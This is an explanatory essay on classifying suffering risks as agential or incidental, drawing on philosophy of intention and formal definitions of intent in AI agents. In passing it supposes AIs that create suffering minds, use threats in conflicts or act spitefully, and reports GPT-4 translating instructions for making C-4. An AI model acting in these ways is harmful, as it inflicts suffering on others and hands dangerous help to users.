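# Agential and Incidental Suffering Risks: The Intent Criterion and Its Hard Cases

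## What are agential and incidental suffering risks?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Writers on the subject mostly consider futures in which a civilisation settles space or creates artificial minds that can suffer, since either could greatly increase the number of sufferers. They call an s-risk agential if an agent causes the suffering intentionally, and incidental if the suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal.

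The term "suffering risk" (s-risk) has no single official definition, and the existing definitions measure the scale of suffering differently. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, requires "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, where significant means large relative to the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. The Center's *S-risks* (2017), based on a conference talk by Max Daniel, requires severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". If we should already expect enormous suffering in the future, an event could meet the 2017 definition but not the 2016 one. People also often reserve the term for outcomes worse than human extinction, according to *S-risks*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The 2016 paper does not, and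 counts as an s-risk an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones.

None of these definitions mentions a cause. A torturer with the right technology could produce an s-risk, and so could a market.

### Baumann's three kinds

The usual way of sorting s-risks by cause goes back to Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which he updated in 2022. Incidental s-risks, in his account, arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal creates a lot of suffering "without anyone actively trying to cause suffering per se". The agents responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may prefer an alternative without it and decline to pay the cost. His leading example is an economy that repeats factory farming on a much larger scale: the producers are after cheap meat, and the cheapest way to get it happens to make animals miserable. (Factory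 farming as it exists today falls short, he notes, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.)

Agential s-risks arise when an agent "actively and intentionally wants to cause harm". The simplest example is a sadist who uses technology to do more damage than one person otherwise could. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. One example would be wild animals on a great many planets enduring hunger, disease and predation as they do on Earth.

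Baumann's natural category shows that he classifies s-risks by the origin of the suffering, regardless of what the suffering is like. If wild animals suffered on a thousand planets where they had evolved, the suffering would be natural. If humans had brought the same animals there while making the planets habitable, it would be incidental. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying of his categories, partly because nobody has observed alien life and partly because he sees little reason to expect a new natural source to appear. The typology's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how it separates agential from incidental s-risks.

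He calls his scenarios informed guesses and says that together they might account for only a small fraction of all s-risks, most of which nobody has thought of yet. Some of the unknown risks could also be agential, if future agents have reasons for deliberate harm that no one anticipates today. He also suggests other ways of dividing the field, for instance by whether the victims are humans, animals or artificial minds.

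### Before the typology

Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk". His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019) has no category for suffering that somebody intends. It lists the spread of wild animals to other planets, simulations detailed enough to contain creatures that feel, "suffering subroutines" (parts of a large computation that resemble the pain programs in our brains) and "black swans", meaning whatever we have failed to imagine. In the scenarios he spells out, the people or machines responsible want something other than suffering. Even in his wartime example, an AI might simulate huge numbers of possible battles only to forecast accurately. Accuracy would require detailed simulations, so the simulated combatants might really suffer. Tomasik puts the probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering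 than it reduces at about 70%, without assuming that anyone intends the suffering.

Althaus and Gloor do draw a line, though in a different place from the later one. A powerful AI that is indifferent to suffering, they argue, would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its objectives. They describe this as suffering for instrumental reasons. Next to it they set suffering for strategic reasons, where one side in a conflict extorts a more compassionate opponent by threatening to bring about something terrible. This separates agents who don't care about suffering from agents who exploit the fact that somebody else does. Neither wants suffering for its own sake. Sadists appear only in passing, as a small minority who might not share the general human preference for less suffering. (The text as it stands dates from an edit in August 2019, so some of the wording may be later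 than 2016.)

Daniel was the first to set intended suffering clearly apart, a year before the typology, and he did it to answer an objection. The objection is that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that somebody would have to aim at it, and hardly anybody would. Daniel replies that an s-risk doesn't need evil intent, because it could also come about by accident or through conflict. He agrees that hardly anybody would aim at such an outcome. He thinks people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to create suffering, and he says evil intent accounts for only "a tiny part" of the worry.

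Daniel's examples of accident include artificial minds that can suffer but have no language, so their makers never notice the suffering. They also include the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent AI that cares only about making paperclips and might run simulations of feeling creatures to learn something useful for its factories. His example of conflict comes from the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to make Greta, an uploaded copy of a human mind, work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt wanted Greta to obey, and Daniel says he "wasn't evil in the sense that he intrinsically valued Greta's suffering".

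This is a narrow idea of evil intent. Matt clearly intends Greta to suffer, since his plan depends on it. Daniel doesn't have to call the case an accident, because he treats conflict as a separate category. Later writers dropped that category, so they had to fit people like Matt into one of the others.

### Two definitions of "agential"

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) uses the three categories and credits them to Baumann, but its definition differs. DiGiovanni writes that an s-risk is agential "if it is intentionally caused by some intelligent being", and incidental if it is a side effect of the actions of agents "who were not trying to cause large amounts of suffering".

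Baumann's definition depends on what the agent wants, while DiGiovanni's depends on whether the agent causes the suffering intentionally. People intentionally do many things they don't want in themselves, such as having a tooth pulled. Matt clearly meets DiGiovanni's criterion, but Baumann's is harder to apply to him. He "wants to cause harm" in the sense that he has chosen harm as his method, but he isn't trying to cause suffering "per se". Taken literally, that phrase puts him in the incidental category with the meat producers.

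Baumann's examples don't settle how literally to take the intent criterion. He classifies "suffering that is instrumental for information gain" as incidental, such as harmful experiments on sentient creatures or an advanced AI that simulates large numbers of minds to learn about human psychology. But he classifies threats as agential, such as when a party to an escalating war threatens to bring about the worst possible outcome so that the other side will yield. He gives no reason for treating the two differently, though the party making the threat wants surrender much as the experimenter wants data. If a risk is agential only when someone desires suffering per se, both cases should be incidental. If using suffering as an instrument is enough, and the suffering in the experiments really is an instrument, both should be agential.

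Except in experiments that study pain itself, "instrumental" can be read charitably as a loose choice of word, since the experiment is useful and the suffering merely comes with it. Most experimenters would be just as happy to get the same data from creatures that felt nothing, whereas a threat works only because the outcome would be terrible for someone. This reading fits Baumann's summary of his incidental cases as ones where suffering is "an unintentional byproduct".

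DiGiovanni is more explicit. He says an AI might have the creation of suffering as "either an intrinsic or instrumental goal", and he counts both as agential. He also counts conflict between AIs as agential, because AIs that fail to reach a compromise may create something bad as a tactic even if none of them intrinsically wants to cause harm. He treats slavery by the same rule. He argues that the suffering slaveholders cause is generally not intentional, because it comes from a lack of moral concern for the victims, but he makes an exception for corporal punishment, where an overseer uses pain to get more work out of a slave.

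Research simulations are harder to classify by intent. DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation that simulates the evolution of life in fine detail, to predict what other civilisations might be like and avoid harmful encounters with them. The simulated organisms could suffer through many generations. He classes this suffering as incidental, and explains that the agents running the simulations might leave it in "to preserve the fidelity of the simulations (or simply to save time and effort)". Agents who leave it in for fidelity have a use for the suffering, because removing it would make their predictions worse, while agents who are only saving effort do not. The fidelity case comes close to the instrumental goal that he calls agential a few paragraphs later.

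The two authors classify research and threats the same way but define the categories differently, so a reader who looked only at their examples could easily miss the disagreement. The 80,000 Hours summary differs even in its examples. It credits the three kinds to the Center for Reducing Suffering, where Baumann published his typology, but it lists indifference to other groups as a source of agential s-risks, whereas Baumann names indifference as one of the two attitudes behind incidental ones. This may just be a slip in a short page.

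| What produces the suffering | Daniel | Baumann | DiGiovanni | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants others to suffer | evil intent | agential | agential | agential |
| Experiments or simulations run for knowledge | accident | incidental | incidental | incidental |
| Harm as a strategy in a conflict | conflict | agential | agential | agential |
| Indifference to the victims | accident | incidental | incidental | agential |
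| Violent entertainment | not discussed | incidental | not discussed | incidental |

The phrase "agential risk" also has an unrelated use. *Agential Risks* (Torres 2016) applies it to agents who could cause an existential catastrophe "through error or terror", and *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) applies it to agents who are willing to destroy the world and get the technology to do it. Neither work is about suffering. In the 2016 sense, even an honest mistake can be agential, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning here.

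### Cases that the definitions leave in doubt

Coercion is the most obvious hard case. A regime that torments artificial minds until they work is agential for DiGiovanni, by the same reasoning as the overseer's whip. For Baumann, it depends on whether "per se" was meant to exclude coercion. Such a regime could also contain both an incidental and an agential s-risk, since overwork and neglect would cause some of the suffering and punishment the rest, and it would be hard to separate the two.

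Everyone who classifies threats treats the resulting suffering as something other than an accident or side effect, yet it is hard to say that the agent wants the suffering when it occurs. The agent making the threat hopes never to carry it out, and once the threat has failed, carrying it out forces nobody to yield. DiGiovanni remarks that AIs have an incentive to avoid this kind of outcome because it is "worse for all parties after the fact".

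Violent entertainment is hard to classify within Baumann's typology. He worries about future simulations that offer the appeal of gladiator fights with victims who really feel what happens to them, and he classifies this risk as incidental. He also describes sadists, who derive pleasure from inflicting pain, and classifies the risk they pose as agential. A spectator who would enjoy the show just as much with unfeeling actors fits the incidental category. One who wants the suffering to be real does not, and the same show may attract both.

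An AI that is mistaken about what suffering is raises a different difficulty. DiGiovanni describes such an AI, which cares about sentient minds but has a flawed conception of happiness, so that it "could intentionally maximize the number of minds in states of suffering". He calls this agential, and the AI does create those minds on purpose. But it believes they are happy and does not want to cause harm, so Baumann's definition of agential does not fit. His definition of incidental doesn't fit much better, because creating these minds is the AI's goal, not a by-product of it.

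The last doubtful case is the most common in history. An owner knows in detail how much his operation makes others suffer, and carries on because the alternative would cost slightly more. He has no use for the suffering and would gladly end it if that cost him nothing. Baumann and DiGiovanni both treat this as clearly incidental, however small the saving and however well the owner understands what the animals or artificial minds are going through.

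## What does it take to cause suffering on purpose?

An agent that knowingly causes suffering may want it for its own sake (an end), use it to get something else (a means), or expect it but have no use for it (a foreseen side effect). A sadist clearly causes suffering on purpose. Baumann's and DiGiovanni's definitions differ over suffering used as a means, and in some of the hardest cases it is unclear whether the suffering is a means or a side effect.

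The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots, whom McMahan calls the Terror Bomber and the Tactical Bomber in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994). The terror bomber attacks a city so that the enemy government, fearing further slaughter, will surrender. The tactical bomber attacks a military facility and foresees that some civilians will die. Suppose both raids kill the same number of people and both pilots know the number beforehand. Neither wants anyone dead for its own sake. But the terror bomber's plan relies on the deaths to bring about the surrender, while the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if every civilian were out of town.

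Jeremy Bentham named this difference in the eighteenth century. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. He called it obliquely intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it did not lead them to act. The terror bomber directly intends the deaths, and the tactical bomber obliquely intends them. Ends and means are both links in the chain, so Bentham separates them from foreseen side effects, but he calls all three intentional.

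In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff gives a quick test for whether an effect was intended: would the action have failed, at least partly, if the effect had not occurred? In his example, Barrett blew a hole in a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Their survival would not have made any part of his plan fail, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain of them.

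Duff adds that Barrett nevertheless killed those people *intentionally*, at least if he was certain that they would die. He argues that, in ordinary English, we bring something about intentionally if we act in order to bring it about, or if we expect it as a side effect and it gives us a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn doesn't mark the snow intentionally, unless there is a reason to leave it unmarked.

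This is awkward for DiGiovanni's definition of an agential s-risk, which depends on the word "intentionally". Anyone who worries about s-risks thinks that astronomical suffering is a reason not to do what would cause it. In Duff's sense, then, everyone who knowingly causes it does so intentionally, including the indifferent slaveholders whose case DiGiovanni classes as incidental. DiGiovanni must mean something narrower. His phrase "intrinsic or instrumental goal" suggests that he counts suffering as intentional only when the agent seeks it as an end or as a means.

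### Three readings of "agential"

The word "agential" therefore has at least three possible readings.

On the **ends-only reading**, which takes Baumann's "per se" literally, suffering is agential only if someone wants it for its own sake. The suffering a sadist causes is therefore agential, but the suffering caused by a terror bomber, or by Matt, who torments Greta only to get an obedient butler, is not.

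On the **ends-and-means reading**, suffering is also agential if someone uses it to get something else. This adds the terror bomber, the overseer with a whip and Matt, but not the tactical bomber or the owner who knows about the suffering and carries on to save a little money. Of the three readings, this one best fits how Baumann and DiGiovanni sort their cases, though it fits their treatment of research simulations less well.

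On the **foresight reading**, suffering is agential whenever the agent knowingly causes it. The tactical bomber and the owner therefore cause agential suffering, as the sadist does. The remaining incidental suffering is mostly suffering that nobody noticed, such as that of Daniel's artificial minds, which cannot report what they feel.

The size of the agential class depends heavily on which reading we choose. On the ends-only reading, it might be about as small as Daniel's "tiny part" of the worry. On the foresight reading, it includes most of Baumann's examples of incidental risk, because people who run factory farms at a cosmic scale would probably know that animals suffer in them. Oddly, the foresight reading also implies that a farm could change from an incidental risk to an agential one on the day its owner read a report about animal pain, even if neither the farm nor his reasons for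 running it changed.

On all three readings, the agent's beliefs matter. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him that way. McMahan makes a similar point about the terror bomber, who may intend to bomb civilians without intending to bomb his cousins if he doesn't know they are among them.

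This helps with one of the cases that the definitions left in doubt, the AI that mistakes suffering for happiness. It intends to create minds in certain states but doesn't know that those states are suffering, so it doesn't cause suffering on purpose under any of the three readings. DiGiovanni calls the case agential anyway. That has some merit, because the AI would work hard to produce exactly those states and would resist attempts to change them. It behaves much more like the sadist than the owner.

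### How an agent treats a means

Michael Bratman's work on intention explains why behaviour is a useful guide here. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he starts from the observation that people are "planning creatures" who settle on plans in advance, and that these plans guide their later actions and coordinate their activities. On this view, an intention plays a role between decision and action, and an agent treats a means it intends differently from an effect it merely expects.

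The agent works out how to bring the means about. As *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts Bratman's point, intentions "pose problems for the agent", which then has to find a way to achieve what it intends. The agent also tracks whether the means is coming about and adjusts if it isn't.

Bratman uses his own pair of pilots to illustrate this. In the passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, Strategic Bomber attacks a plant and Terror Bomber attacks a school. Both know that the children will die, and both missions weaken the enemy equally. Many writers use such pairs to discuss the doctrine of double effect, the moral principle that harm is harder to justify when it is intended than when it is merely foreseen. Bratman says he is mainly interested in the psychology underlying the principle. Suppose the enemy moves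 the children to another town the night before the raid. Terror Bomber must then find out where they went and change his route, while Strategic Bomber flies as planned and may well be relieved.

That interest in psychology suits a classification of s-risks, whose first task is to sort causes rather than assign blame. The farm owner doesn't think about how to make his hens miserable or keep track of their misery, and he wouldn't compensate if a new breed turned out to feel less. The overseer has to consider which punishment will hurt enough, watches whether it does, and hits harder if the slave gets used to it. So if something relieves the suffering, the overseer will tend to restore it and the owner won't. But the overseer also has a reason to stop once the punishment has worked, while nobody is trying to raise or lower the hens' misery.

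Tracking suffering is weak evidence that an agent intends it. A farmer may monitor stress in animals because stress spoils the meat, and a tactical bomber may count the civilian dead for a report. The telling sign of intent is that the agent acts to raise the suffering again after it falls.

### The closeness problem

Moral philosophers identified a problem with the idea of an intended means well before anyone wrote about s-risks. As McMahan relates, Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to die, only to appear dead for long enough to frighten the government into surrendering. His plan would still succeed if they all survived in deep shelters without the government knowing, so by Duff's test of failure he never intended their deaths.

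McMahan calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent intends only what it believes is minimally necessary for its goal, under the description that makes it useful. This leads to the problem of closeness, because the deaths are so close to what the pilot needs that it seems absurd to say the pilot doesn't intend them.

On the narrow conception, very little suffering would count as inflicted as a means. An overseer needs the slave to work faster, and a slave who responded to the whip in the same way but felt nothing would serve him just as well. Similarly, Matt only needs Greta to give in. Both cases would therefore be incidental, and the ends-and-means reading would cover little more than the ends-only reading. A few cases would still count, such as an experimenter who studies pain itself, or an extortionist whose opponent can check that the suffering is real.

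Philippa Foot replied that some effects are so close to what the agent strictly intends that we must treat them as if they were intended too. McMahan objects that this counts too many effects as intended. Suppose someone's only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Thomas Aquinas say that the defender can intend only to stop the attacker, while foreseeing that the flames will kill him, and McMahan finds this plausible. But if killing people is close enough to making them appear dead to count as intended, killing the attacker seems close enough to stopping him. The same problem arises with suffering. Confining animals in tiny cages is causally very close to making them miserable, so a generous standard of closeness would imply that the meat producer intends their misery. It is hard to find a principled standard on which the overseer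 intends suffering but the producer does not.

Warren Quinn accepted the narrow conception and based the doctrine instead on a distinction between direct and indirect agency. Agency is direct when victims come to harm partly because the agent is "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose". It is indirect when the agent has no such use for them, or when the part he intends them to play does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber certainly intends the blast to hit the civilians, and for Quinn that makes his agency direct, whether or not he strictly intends their deaths. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians, so his agency is indirect.

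Quinn's distinction gives the answer that most people want about the bombers, but it would class far more s-risks as agential. A meat producer deliberately involves his animals in something that furthers his purpose and makes them suffer. The same goes for simulated combatants in a forecast, creatures in an experiment and slaves who suffer from overwork. Baumann's leading example of an incidental s-risk would therefore become agential, along with most of the others. Only bystanders, such as wild animals living where a civilisation dumps its waste, would clearly remain incidental. Quinn's distinction may well matter morally, but it requires only that the victims be useful to the agent, while the intent criterion requires that their suffering be useful.

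McMahan thinks that Quinn's version is too broad even for its original purpose. Suppose you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows, and lightning kills him. You involved him for your own purposes and he was harmed as a result, so your agency is apparently direct, even though the risk was one in a million and you didn't think about it. To avoid this, Quinn limits the principle to acts that would violate somebody's rights regardless of the principle. But then it no longer covers the case where you send your uncle out *hoping* that lightning will kill him, since asking a man to close some windows violates no right.

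In McMahan's revision, agency is direct if what the agent strictly intends for the victim is itself bad for the victim. It is also direct if the agent believes that the intended effect is harmful under another description, or that it is enough to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. Much then depends on what the agent knows. Agency is direct for a producer who knows that cages make hens miserable, but not for someone who creates minds without realising that they suffer. Applied to s-risks, this criterion gives nearly the same results as the foresight reading, except that it excludes bystanders.

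Duff asks which effects an agent can separate. A man who wants to try out his new guillotine on somebody can't claim that he intended the decapitation and merely foresaw the death. A drinker, however, can intend to drink whisky without intending the hangover. Duff suggests that two effects are inseparable if the first cannot occur without the second, though he is uncertain about this.

This could become a practical question with artificial minds, such as those in the detailed simulations of evolution that DiGiovanni imagines. If an exact enough simulation of an animal in pain is itself an animal in pain, then a researcher who intends the exact simulation also intends the pain, and the suffering is agential on the ends-and-means reading. If the same computation could run without anyone feeling anything, the pain is a separate effect that the researcher may foresee without intending. Under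 Duff's approach, we would therefore need a theory of consciousness to classify these simulations.

### A formal definition

Researchers defining intention in artificial systems have replaced Bentham's chain of causes with a comparison of options. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) begin with an informal version in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose an agent's action produced some outcome, and imagine that another action were certain to produce it too. If the other action would then serve the agent equally well, the agent intended the outcome.

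In one example from the literature, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. By the same test, a terror bomber intends the deaths he causes, because he would have no reason to bomb if those deaths, and the surrender that follows from them, were guaranteed.

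The full definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Leaving out its treatment of chance, its core is an inequality:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed at Y_π)

Here π is the policy the agent follows, its rule for what to do in each situation, and π′ is an alternative from a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. EU is expected utility, the average value to the agent of what would happen, calculated with the agent's own beliefs about causes and effects. Y is a set of outcomes, and Y_π is how those outcomes turn out if the agent follows π. On the right-hand side, the agent switches to π′, but the outcomes in Y still turn out as they would have under π, along with whatever follows from them. If the agent would then do at least as well as under π, the outcomes in Y account for its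 preference for π over π′.

An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set Y that satisfies the inequality, and no smaller part of Y does. The second condition excludes side effects. The insurance money and the burnt car together satisfy the inequality for Bob, but the money alone does too, which makes the burnt car a side effect. An agent can still intend several outcomes at once. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these. She intends all three, but not the charity newsletter she also receives.

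For cases involving chance, Ward and colleagues fix an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's choice affects whether it happens. An algorithm that tries to keep people watching videos therefore doesn't intentionally cause the "watching" of a user who has fallen asleep with the app on. They prove that an agent never intentionally causes something it believes it cannot affect, and point out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome lacks this property. This result seems right for s-risks, because a sadist who enjoys the suffering of wild animals on planets he can never reach does not thereby create an agential risk.

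The formal definitions don't solve the closeness problem, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where one man's body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but doesn't intend to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, which stops the trolley, the same person intends his death. They suggest that the second model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

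We have the same choice with an overseer who whips his workers. He intends the pain if we draw the causal chain as whip, pain, work, but not if we draw it as whip, *pressure to obey*, work, with the felt pain on a side branch. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion, the first chain suits a human overseer, who has probably never imagined a whipping that works without hurting. It may suit a civilisation less well if its engineers design minds and know how to create the pressure without the pain. If they don't bother to leave the pain out, their reasons look more like the farm owner's.

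The foresight reading also has a formal counterpart. Ward and colleagues capture only direct intent, as they acknowledge. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton 2021) also defines oblique intent, which can cover an algorithm's almost certain side effects. In an example of this kind from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the murder of the passengers. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds the idea to existing formal accounts and warns that a narrow definition of intent can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. That concern is about holding the makers and users of algorithms to account. It is a good reason to count foreseen harm, but a much weaker reason to treat foreseen harm as the same *kind of cause* as intended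 harm.

### Two offers

A numerical example helps clarify the three readings. Suppose a plan causes 100 units of suffering and is worth 10 to an agent, apart from any feelings the agent has about suffering. The agent then receives one of two offers. Offer A removes the suffering and whatever depended on it, but changes nothing else. Offer B reaches the same goal by a painless route, which lowers the plan's value from 10 to 9.

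An agent that values each unit of suffering at +0.05 gets 10 + 100 × 0.05 = 15 from the original plan. Offer A would leave it with 10 and Offer B with 9, so it refuses both. The other three agents in the table place no positive value on suffering.

| Agent | Plan as it stands | Offer A: suffering removed free | Offer B: painless route at a cost of 1 | Most it would pay for a painless route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
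| Values each unit at +0.05 | 15 | 10, refuses | 9, refuses | nothing; it would want 5 as compensation |
| Needs the suffering as a means | 10 | 0 (goal lost), refuses | 9, refuses | 0 |
| Is indifferent | 10 | 10, no preference | 9, refuses | 0 |
| Disvalues each unit at 0.005 | 9.5 | 10, accepts | 9, refuses | 0.5 |

All four agents refuse Offer B. This is uncomfortable because Offer B is a much more familiar kind of choice, in which a humane alternative exists and costs a little more. Someone who sees an agent refuse it learns only that the agent doesn't disvalue the suffering by more than 0.01 per unit. The agent could be a sadist, an extortionist, an indifferent machine, or an owner who mildly regrets the suffering.

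Offer A is more informative. The agents that want or need the suffering refuse to have it removed even when nothing is asked in return, the indifferent agent doesn't mind either way, and the mildly sorry one accepts. Refusing Offer A is therefore a fair test for the ends-and-means reading. The offers don't matter on the foresight reading, because all four agents know they are causing suffering and so count as agential.

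We can distinguish an agent that enjoys suffering from one that only uses it by varying the value of the painless route. If that route added 1 to the value of the goal, it would be worth 11. The agent that needs suffering as a means would take it, because it only wants the goal. The agent that values suffering would still prefer the painful route, which is worth 15 to it, unless the painless route added more than 5.

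The last column gives the price of avoidance, the most an agent would pay to reach its goal without the suffering. This price doesn't measure how purposeful the suffering is. It is zero both for the indifferent agent and for the one that needs suffering as a means, though the ends-and-means reading counts only the second as causing suffering on purpose. If the second agent dislikes the suffering by 0.005 per unit, its plan is worth 9.5. It still refuses Offer A, because accepting would mean giving up the goal, but it would now pay up to 0.5 for a painless route. It would still be causing suffering on purpose, yet it would accept a painless route slightly more readily than the indifferent agent.

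The offers can also give a different result from the formal definition. Suppose the goal is worth 16 to the first agent, pursuing it takes effort worth 6, and the agent's enjoyment of the suffering is worth 5, so the plan is worth 15 overall. If the goal were guaranteed, the agent could do nothing and get 16. The goal alone therefore satisfies the inequality, so the suffering drops out of the minimal set and counts as unintended. Yet the agent would refuse to have the suffering removed for free, because it enjoys the suffering, though not enough to make the effort for that alone. Duff allows for this possibility when he says that an agent may want a side effect without acting in order to bring it about.

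We can avoid this problem by changing the reference set, the alternatives against which the agent's plan is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open which alternatives to include, and their job-hunting example shows that the choice changes the answer. A man takes a job that will earn him $1,000 and impress his girlfriend. He intends both if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. If we compare the agent's plan with a painless version of the same plan, worth 10, then guaranteeing the suffering as well raises that version's value to 15, so the suffering counts as intended. This seems the better comparison for s-risks, because we care much more about why an agent picked the version of its plan with suffering in it than about why it acted at all.

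Such tests may even be possible on a system whose goals nobody knows. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to an agent from earlier research, trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and formal definitions agree for an agent that always chooses optimally and changes course only when it gains by doing so, but acknowledge that real systems may not meet that standard.

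Ward and colleagues also report a doubtful result from the test. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the prompt added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think that it may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the prompt named the explosive, or that naming it may have led the model to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Offer A has the same weakness, because nobody can offer to remove suffering without mentioning it. An agent that had never noticed the suffering might accept at once, just as an agent that had known about it all along and was mildly sorry would.

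## When do agents want suffering for its own sake?

An agent wants suffering for its own sake if it would refuse to have the suffering removed even when it had everything else it wanted. Such suffering is agential on the ends-only reading, and therefore on the two wider readings too. Sadists are the obvious example, and people motivated by group hatred or retribution seem to qualify too. Daniel doubted that anyone would build an AI with this goal, but some humans seem to have acquired it without anyone giving it to them. This raises the questions of how common the goal is and where it comes from.

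### Sadism and spite

Psychologists often define sadism by the pleasure it gives. *The pleasures of hurting others* (Buckels) describes everyday sadism as a disposition to take pleasure in others' suffering. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) leaves pleasure out and defines sadism as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering", given a certain context. The preference may hold in all circumstances, or only when the sadist believes that the victim deserves to suffer. Someone who wants a criminal to suffer, tries to bring it about and considers it fair, but doesn't enjoy it, is a sadist by Buhler's definition but not by Buckels's. Buhler's definition suits the study of s-risks better, because an AI could pursue suffering without feeling anything.

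If a woman hurts people only because she enjoys it, we could offer her a drug that gives the same pleasure. If she takes the drug and leaves her victims alone, their suffering was only a means to pleasure, so it was not agential on the ends-only reading. One could reply that she enjoys the suffering only because she already wants it, and that the drug would be a poor substitute. Buhler's definition avoids this dispute because it starts from the agent's preference.

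Buhler warns that many acts look sadistic but aren't. A crowd at a bullfight, for instance, may simply lack empathy for the bull and enjoy an impressive display. Questionnaires meant to measure sadism include statements such as "Watching a fist-fight excites me" and "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", but people could agree with either without wanting anyone to suffer. Buhler gives more weight to statements like "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment", which a substantial number of survey respondents endorse. He also points to acts with no obvious further purpose, such as sending flashing images to people with epilepsy to try to trigger seizures.

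Spite is a closely related preference. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes a general wish to frustrate others, vengefulness towards apparent wrongdoers, and spite against a particular group. Spite differs from sadism in targeting what others want rather than what they feel. They usually go together because creatures that suffer generally want it to stop, and Buhler says sadism can be seen as a version of spite. But a spiteful agent might be satisfied with frustrating an agent that feels nothing, for example by stopping an unfeeling paperclip maximiser from making any paperclips.

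| What the agent wants | Sadism (Buckels) | Sadism (Buhler) | Spite (Macé and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's pain, which it enjoys | yes | yes | yes |
| A wrongdoer's pain, which it thinks fair but doesn't enjoy | no | yes | yes |
| A rival's failure, whatever the rival feels | no | no | yes |
| Fewer crimes, with pain as a deterrent | no | no | no |

If the intent criterion is applied strictly, the suffering that spite causes may therefore be a side effect. An agent that wants to thwart a billion people might be just as satisfied if they were thwarted and didn't mind. This is the closeness problem again. The case for a generous standard of closeness is even stronger for a spiteful agent that knows its victims will be miserable than for the terror bomber.

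### Experiments on sadism and spite

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether people who score high on sadism questionnaires also behave cruelly, and whether sadism predicts anything beyond what psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (the "Dark Triad") already predict.

In their first study, 71 psychology students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. About 27% chose to kill and another 27% chose to help. The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in sadism, after adjusting for the Dark Triad, gender and fear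 of bugs. Among students who scored high on sadism, those who killed bugs reported much more pleasure than those who didn't.

This result is fragile. The odds ratio was 3.41, where 1 would mean no relationship, but its confidence interval ran from 1.09 to 10.76. Without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs, the relationship was not statistically significant (p = .10). The researchers also deliberately offered no pleasant option, so a student who chose the grinder may only have disliked it less than the ice water.

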